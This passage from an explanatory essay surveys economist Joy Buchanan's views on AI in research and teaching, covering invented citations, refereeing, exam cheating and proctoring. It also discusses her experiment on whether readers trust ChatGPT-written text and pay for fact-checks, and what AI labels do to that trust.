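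That interpretation includes the claim that the same auditors would have been almost unanimous if asked who owns credit risk. Nobody asked them, so the claim deserved more suspicion than it got. It may well be right, since the textbook answer is clear, but it is a guess presented as a finding, and a fact-checker can't look it up as they could a fake citation.

Buchanan mentions in announcing their 2026 citation paper that her co-author Stephen Hill uses AI even more than she does, but she doesn't describe how he uses it. She wanted to separate their team from people who dismiss LLMs as "stochastic parrots", programs that merely recombine text. She expects AI to qualify soon for the academic prizes that now go to humans.

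She has had to reconsider one of her hopes about programming. In 2023 she suggested that LLMs would take over the tedious parts of technical jobs, that more people would then enjoy the work, and that the supply of programmers would grow. In late 2026, in *Does AI make salaried programmers happier?*, she published the views of a friend who programs for a living. The friend agrees that AI makes debugging easier and coding faster, but says that only the hard tasks are left and that employers expect more without raising pay. The friend had also liked typing code. This is one person's experience, but it reveals a weakness in Buchanan's 2023 argument, in which she assumed that AI would take over the tasks people disliked.

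Buchanan sees the most serious trouble for research in refereeing, and there she mostly defers to Makowsky. Makowsky estimates that a proper referee report takes between half a day and a day and a half of unpaid work, and that ChatGPT can produce a passable imitation in under an hour. Makowsky expects the worst effects at lower-ranked journals, which already struggle to find referees. These are educated guesses from an author who has received such reports, not a count of them. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan 2026), an economic theory paper, models a market in which authors polish papers with AI while reviewers use it to avoid the effort of evaluating them.

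The July roundup makes the same point with a favorite saying, "readers are that which is scarce". Careful reading has not become easy the way writing has. Makowsky proposes that economists write fewer papers, so that journals can afford to pay referees and hold them to a higher standard, though he doubts that anyone will like it. Buchanan was no more hopeful in her August post, where she wrote that the lasting problem is that "nothing is free but no one wants to pay."

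## What does Buchanan advise teachers and students, and do readers check what they read?

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Buchanan demonstrated it live in class and assumed that she was giving her students their first look at a language model. (Her autumn 2023 post *Video for new ChatGPT users* dates this to "December 2023", which was still in the future.) By the time she wrote that post, she assumed that all her students had tried it. Colleagues around the country were regularly complaining to her about students' poor attempts to get GPT to do their coursework, and she wrote that "the experiment is being run." Her assumption about the students looks about right. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,100 American college students in which about 90% said they used generative AI, for tasks ranging from drafting assignments to clarifying difficult concepts.

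### Showing students how a model goes wrong

Buchanan wants students to know how the models fail before they rely on them. In *How ChatGPT works from geography and Stephen Wolfram*, she recommended her citation paper for undergraduates about to use ChatGPT for a writing assignment, because it is short and simple. Its online appendix contains ChatGPT's answers on a wide range of economic topics, so a class can examine the decent prose and the fake references together. For GPT4GEO, the geography study with the three wrong mountains, she suggested going through the pictures in class instead of assigning the paper.

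In February 2026 Buchanan added an exercise that needs no computer, described in *Telephone Classroom Game for Teaching Large Language Models*. Students pass around a sheet of paper and write a sentence together, one word at a time. The sheet, provided in *LLM Telephone Game*, has twelve boxes. The first player circles either "Until" or "Except" and writes two candidates for the second word. Each later player reads the sentence so far, circles one candidate, and writes two for the next word, until the last player writes a single word to finish the sentence. Buchanan likes to have several sheets going around a quiet room at once, so that most of the class hears each sentence for the first time when someone reads it aloud.

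The two candidates represent the top of a model's much longer ranked list, and a player picks a favorite where a model would usually draw at random. But the game resembles a model in the way that matters most for citations, because players have to follow grammar and logic but don't have to make the sentence true. If a teacher started a sheet with an economist's surname and a year, the class would probably produce a believable title for a paper that nobody wrote.

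Buchanan also advises colleagues to watch for invented references when they grade or referee. Looking up two or three needn't take long, though real references prove very little about who wrote the essay.

### Paper exams and term papers

Buchanan believes that college students should be writing. In *Be Posting Always*, in spring 2023, she wrote that she still assigned papers "even though it nearly kills me at the end of every semester". In 2021 she urged parents to read fantasy stories with their children, which she thought more valuable than games that try to trick five-year-olds into programming. She reasoned that at twenty the child will need to understand a textbook about a technology that no one alive today understands.

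She gave older students different advice. In 2023 she told an auditorium of students in Indiana to learn to code if they didn't hate the work too much. In *Learn to Ode 2026*, from early 2026, she asked whether that was still good advice. She noted that people were rediscovering the English degree, and she suggested economics as a blend of technical and soft skills.

Buchanan's fullest statement on teaching is *Students still need to learn principles*, from summer 2025. She argues that professors of introductory courses "should not change all that much in response to AI." They should still require some memorization and, when possible, give exams on paper. She reasons that people need some knowledge in their heads to use a machine well, just as a calculator is little use to someone who has never heard of a square root. The mid-career professionals who brag that ChatGPT does their work already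 know what to ask for, but a 20-year-old may not. She would save heavy use of AI for fourth-year classes, where students can practice on projects like those they will do at work.

Buchanan was less sure how long this would last. She had no expert answer on how people who never learned to code manage with AI coding tools, and she acknowledged that writing exam answers by hand might one day seem as unnecessary as learning the violin.

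Even a teacher who cares little about memorization has a strong reason to supervise exams. A reading list that Buchanan posted in 2025 includes a 2023 paper by Geerling, Mateer and colleagues on a standard test of college economics. ChatGPT ranked in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students who took the test at the end of a principles course. So by 2023, a teacher could no longer tell what a student knew from an unsupervised test at that level.

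Roberto Serrano's economics class at Brown University suggests how bad cheating can get. Fortune (2026) reported that Serrano gave a take-home exam, suspected widespread cheating, and confronted the class. Afterwards, 27 students dropped the course, including 22 who had scored 100 on the take-home. Only 59 students took the in-person final, and 19 of them failed. The final may have been harder, so cheating may not explain the whole drop in grades. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for so many students with perfect scores to leave.

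Students who cheat also seem to learn less. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, describes results that fit Buchanan's fear about replacement test-takers. A teacher who graded only the homework would have seen improvement and missed the drop in exam results.

Buchanan thinks AI makes "a great tutor", and there is some evidence for that. Economists at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse built a chatbot called Macro Buddy, which guides students through their reasoning and avoids giving direct answers, and tried it without web access in an undergraduate macroeconomics class. They reported in Fortune that exam scores rose when students combined the tool with discussion among themselves, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement. Buchanan is still cautious about teaching by software. Writing about Alpha School, a private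 school where children learn academic subjects from apps, she accepted that most children can pick up basic facts that way. But she also pointed out that the school charges $40,000 a year and employs many adults, and that free online lecture courses had once raised similar hopes and disappointed.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University whom Buchanan often cites, would go much further than she does. In an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) summarizes, he argues that college classes should devote significant time to learning how to use AI. Buchanan also wants students to learn this, so they disagree mainly about when. Starting early does little harm if students can pick up a field's vocabulary while working with a model. Buchanan believes they need the vocabulary first, in which case starting early produces people who can't tell whether the answer is any good. The Macro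 Buddy trial doesn't settle this, because its designers built the tool to withhold answers that ordinary chatbots supply on request.

Her Samford colleague Art Carden judges uses of AI by whether they are honest. In a January 2026 essay for Econlib, he compares AI to the power loader, the mechanical suit Ripley wears in the film *Aliens*. In his view, using AI to clean up an essay is like using the suit to move heavy things, while passing off AI text as one's own is like using it to fake a workout. A reader replied that students run little risk of getting caught.

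In *The Empire Strikes Back against AI Cheating*, from spring 2026, Buchanan predicts that monitoring exams will become a trivial part of teaching within ten years. She doesn't give remote exams, and she has spent many hours writing tests that are hard to cheat on and watching students take them. But she has heard that proctoring software can now use a student's phone as a second camera, and she thinks instructors who take the technology seriously will "largely win this year" on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. She compares human proctors to truck drivers, whom she also expects machines to replace.

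She admits that the software still flags honest students. The instructor in her example teaches four sections of 100 students each, so if the software wrongly flagged even 2% of them, someone would have to review recordings to clear eight honest students after every exam. Buchanan doesn't discuss privacy, although remote proctoring can require students to film their rooms and give the software access to their cameras and microphones.

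She suggests that the same technology could bring back the research paper, if students wrote it on a monitored computer that blocked AI. She suspects that the real obstacle is finding enough people to read the papers. AI might help with that. She took up the question in 2025, in a short essay for the podcast EconTalk about an interview with the education writer Daisy Christodoulou. Christodoulou complains that much written feedback is too vague to use. One middle school student, told to make his scientific inquiries more systematic, said he would have done that the first time if he had known how.

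### Will readers pay for a fact-check?

Buchanan's worry about readers led her and Will Hickman, her co-author on the January 2023 post, to run an experiment on whether people would check a text if checking cost them something. They expected readers to trust human authors more than ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was known to make mistakes.

Buchanan and Hickman (2023) registered the study as *Do People Trust ChatGPT to Write Accurate Statements?* and collected the data that summer. They planned for 450 participants. A computer would assign 150 to read a paragraph labelled as ChatGPT's work and 150 to read one labelled as a human's. The other 150 would read a paragraph with no label, written by a human for about half of them and by ChatGPT for the rest. They asked the participants who saw no label to guess who wrote the paragraph.

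Every participant then chose to trust the paragraph, not trust it, or buy a fact-check. Participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether the paragraph contained errors. Those who bought the fact-check gave up part of the bonus but were certain to receive the rest.

A check is worth buying when the smaller certain bonus exceeds what the reader can expect from judging alone. Let B be the full bonus, F the smaller one, and q the reader's estimate of the chance that the paragraph has no errors. Suppose for simplicity that a correct "trust" and a correct "not trust" both pay B, and a wrong answer pays nothing. Trusting is then worth qB on average and not trusting is worth (1 − q)B, so the reader should buy the check when

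F > B × max(q, 1 − q)

If B were $3 and F were $2, a reader should buy a check whenever q is between one third and two thirds. A reader who is 90% sure that the paragraph is accurate expects $2.70 from trusting it and should not buy a check. The same is true of a reader who is 90% sure that it contains an error. Buying a check is therefore a sign of uncertainty, and someone who thoroughly distrusts ChatGPT has no reason to do it. Cautious people will also buy more often than the formula implies, because they prefer a sure $2 to an 80% chance of $3, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups.

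"Do people trust humans more than ChatGPT?" was published in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* in 2024. In *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE*, Buchanan answers the title question with "It's complicated." Readers who saw no authorship labels were more likely to trust a paragraph if they believed a human had written it. Readers who saw labels showed no significant difference in trust between human and AI authors. Compared with readers without labels, they were also less confident in their own judgment of the paragraph's accuracy and bought more fact-checks.

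The increase in fact-checks is the most secure of these results because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. The finding about unlabelled readers is weaker because their beliefs about the author were not assigned. A reader who noticed something dubious in a paragraph might have distrusted it and therefore guessed that ChatGPT wrote it.

The paper describes the lack of a difference among readers who saw labels as "equal skepticism", which is a little too strong. With 150 people in each group and about half of them choosing to trust, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference for human authors.

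### What a label does

Buchanan concluded from the labels that an EU obligation to disclose that content "was generated by AI" would affect behavior, because people read differently when they have to think at the start about where a text came from. She counts this as a benefit because she thinks caution and fact-checking are good.

Buchanan thought that telling participants a human wrote a paragraph may also have made them suspicious. This seems likely, since few texts outside a laboratory carry such a notice. If so, the extra checking came at least partly from raising the subject of authorship, and a rule that labels only AI text would not raise it for everything else people read.

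A rule that AI text must carry a label might make readers less careful with unlabelled text, because they will tend to assume that a person wrote it. In the experiment, readers who saw no label trusted the text more when they believed a person had written it. An operator who ignored the rule would benefit from this trust. Buchanan's comparison between regulation and the groups who saw labels therefore works best for a rule that requires labels on all text, which she doesn't propose.

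The extra checking also hardly counts as critical reading, because the readers who saw the labels doubted their own ability to spot errors and paid for someone else's answer. That was sensible when they could buy a reliable answer, but readers of a news article or a medical website rarely can.

PsyPost describes a later experiment that suggests how much the offer matters. The researchers chose less polarizing policy questions, such as whether college athletes should receive salaries, so that participants would be open to persuasion. They showed each participant short AI-written arguments with a label crediting an expert AI model, a label crediting a human expert, or no label. The labels did not stop people from believing the messages.

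This is consistent with Buchanan and Hickman, who also found little difference between the two labels, but it counts against the broader idea that a label alone makes people skeptical. The word "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion, and the study measured persuasion without letting participants buy a fact-check. The two experiments suggest that a label can lead people to use a fact-check when one is easy to get, but has much less effect when they have only their own judgment.

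That judgment often rests on whether a claim sounds right. Dolan (2026) reports on a study in which people found health advice from human nurses more credible than advice from AI. Buchanan and Hickman did not find such a preference among their readers who saw labels. But the content of the health advice often mattered more than its source, and people judged both sources partly by whether the recommendation matched their expectations. Judging advice this way gives readers little protection against a language model, which is very good at producing what they would expect.

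Buchanan says in the same post as the label results that the world has enough good writers and too few good readers, though she adds that she lacked time to develop the idea. Labels cannot do much about this, because a reader who sees a label still needs time to look up claims and enough knowledge to recognize which ones need checking. This is one reason her advice to teachers emphasizes reading and basic vocabulary so heavily.

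### Will people stop checking as the models improve?

In March 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he usually had to check GPT's work for convincing fakes. He said the "scary thing" was that people would check less and less as the models got better. Altman was "of two minds". He thought people were more sophisticated users of technology than they get credit for, and understood the need to check anything "mission-critical". Fridman replied that journalists didn't seem to understand it.

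Buchanan discussed the exchange in *Notes on ChatGPT from Sama with Lex*. She noted that no one really expects the hallucination rate to reach zero. She wondered whether Altman sincerely believed that people would use the tool well or was "just being a salesman", but she didn't side with either man.

The logic of her experiment partly supports both Fridman and Altman. Suppose that checking a claim takes $5 worth of time and a missed error costs $50. If 30% of a model's claims are wrong, skipping the check costs $15 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If only 2% are wrong, skipping it costs $1, and a sensible person stops checking, as Fridman predicted. But if a missed error would cost $10,000, as it might in a court filing, skipping the check still costs $200 on average, and Altman's sophisticated user keeps checking.

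Fridman's fear can come true even if everyone behaves sensibly by this standard. If 30% of 1,000 references are fake, and authors check 95% of the references and remove every fake they find, 15 fakes remain. If a better model invents only 2% of the references and the authors stop checking, 20 remain.

The calculation also assumes that a mistake hurts the person responsible for checking. That was true in the experiment, where participants were protecting their own bonus. But when an author skips a check to save time, much of the harm from a mistake falls on readers who believe the result. Altman's confidence in users is least convincing in such cases, because a user can know that models hallucinate and still leave the checking to someone else.

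Repeating the 2023 experiment with a current model would help test Fridman's prediction. If readers bought fewer fact-checks, that would support him, though researchers would also need to measure the accuracy of the new paragraphs before calling the readers careless. Buchanan has said she would be interested to see how the results change by 2033. When a prospective co-author worried that any paper on LLMs would soon be out of date, she answered that researchers should write them anyway, because old results become useful benchmarks if the technology moves quickly.
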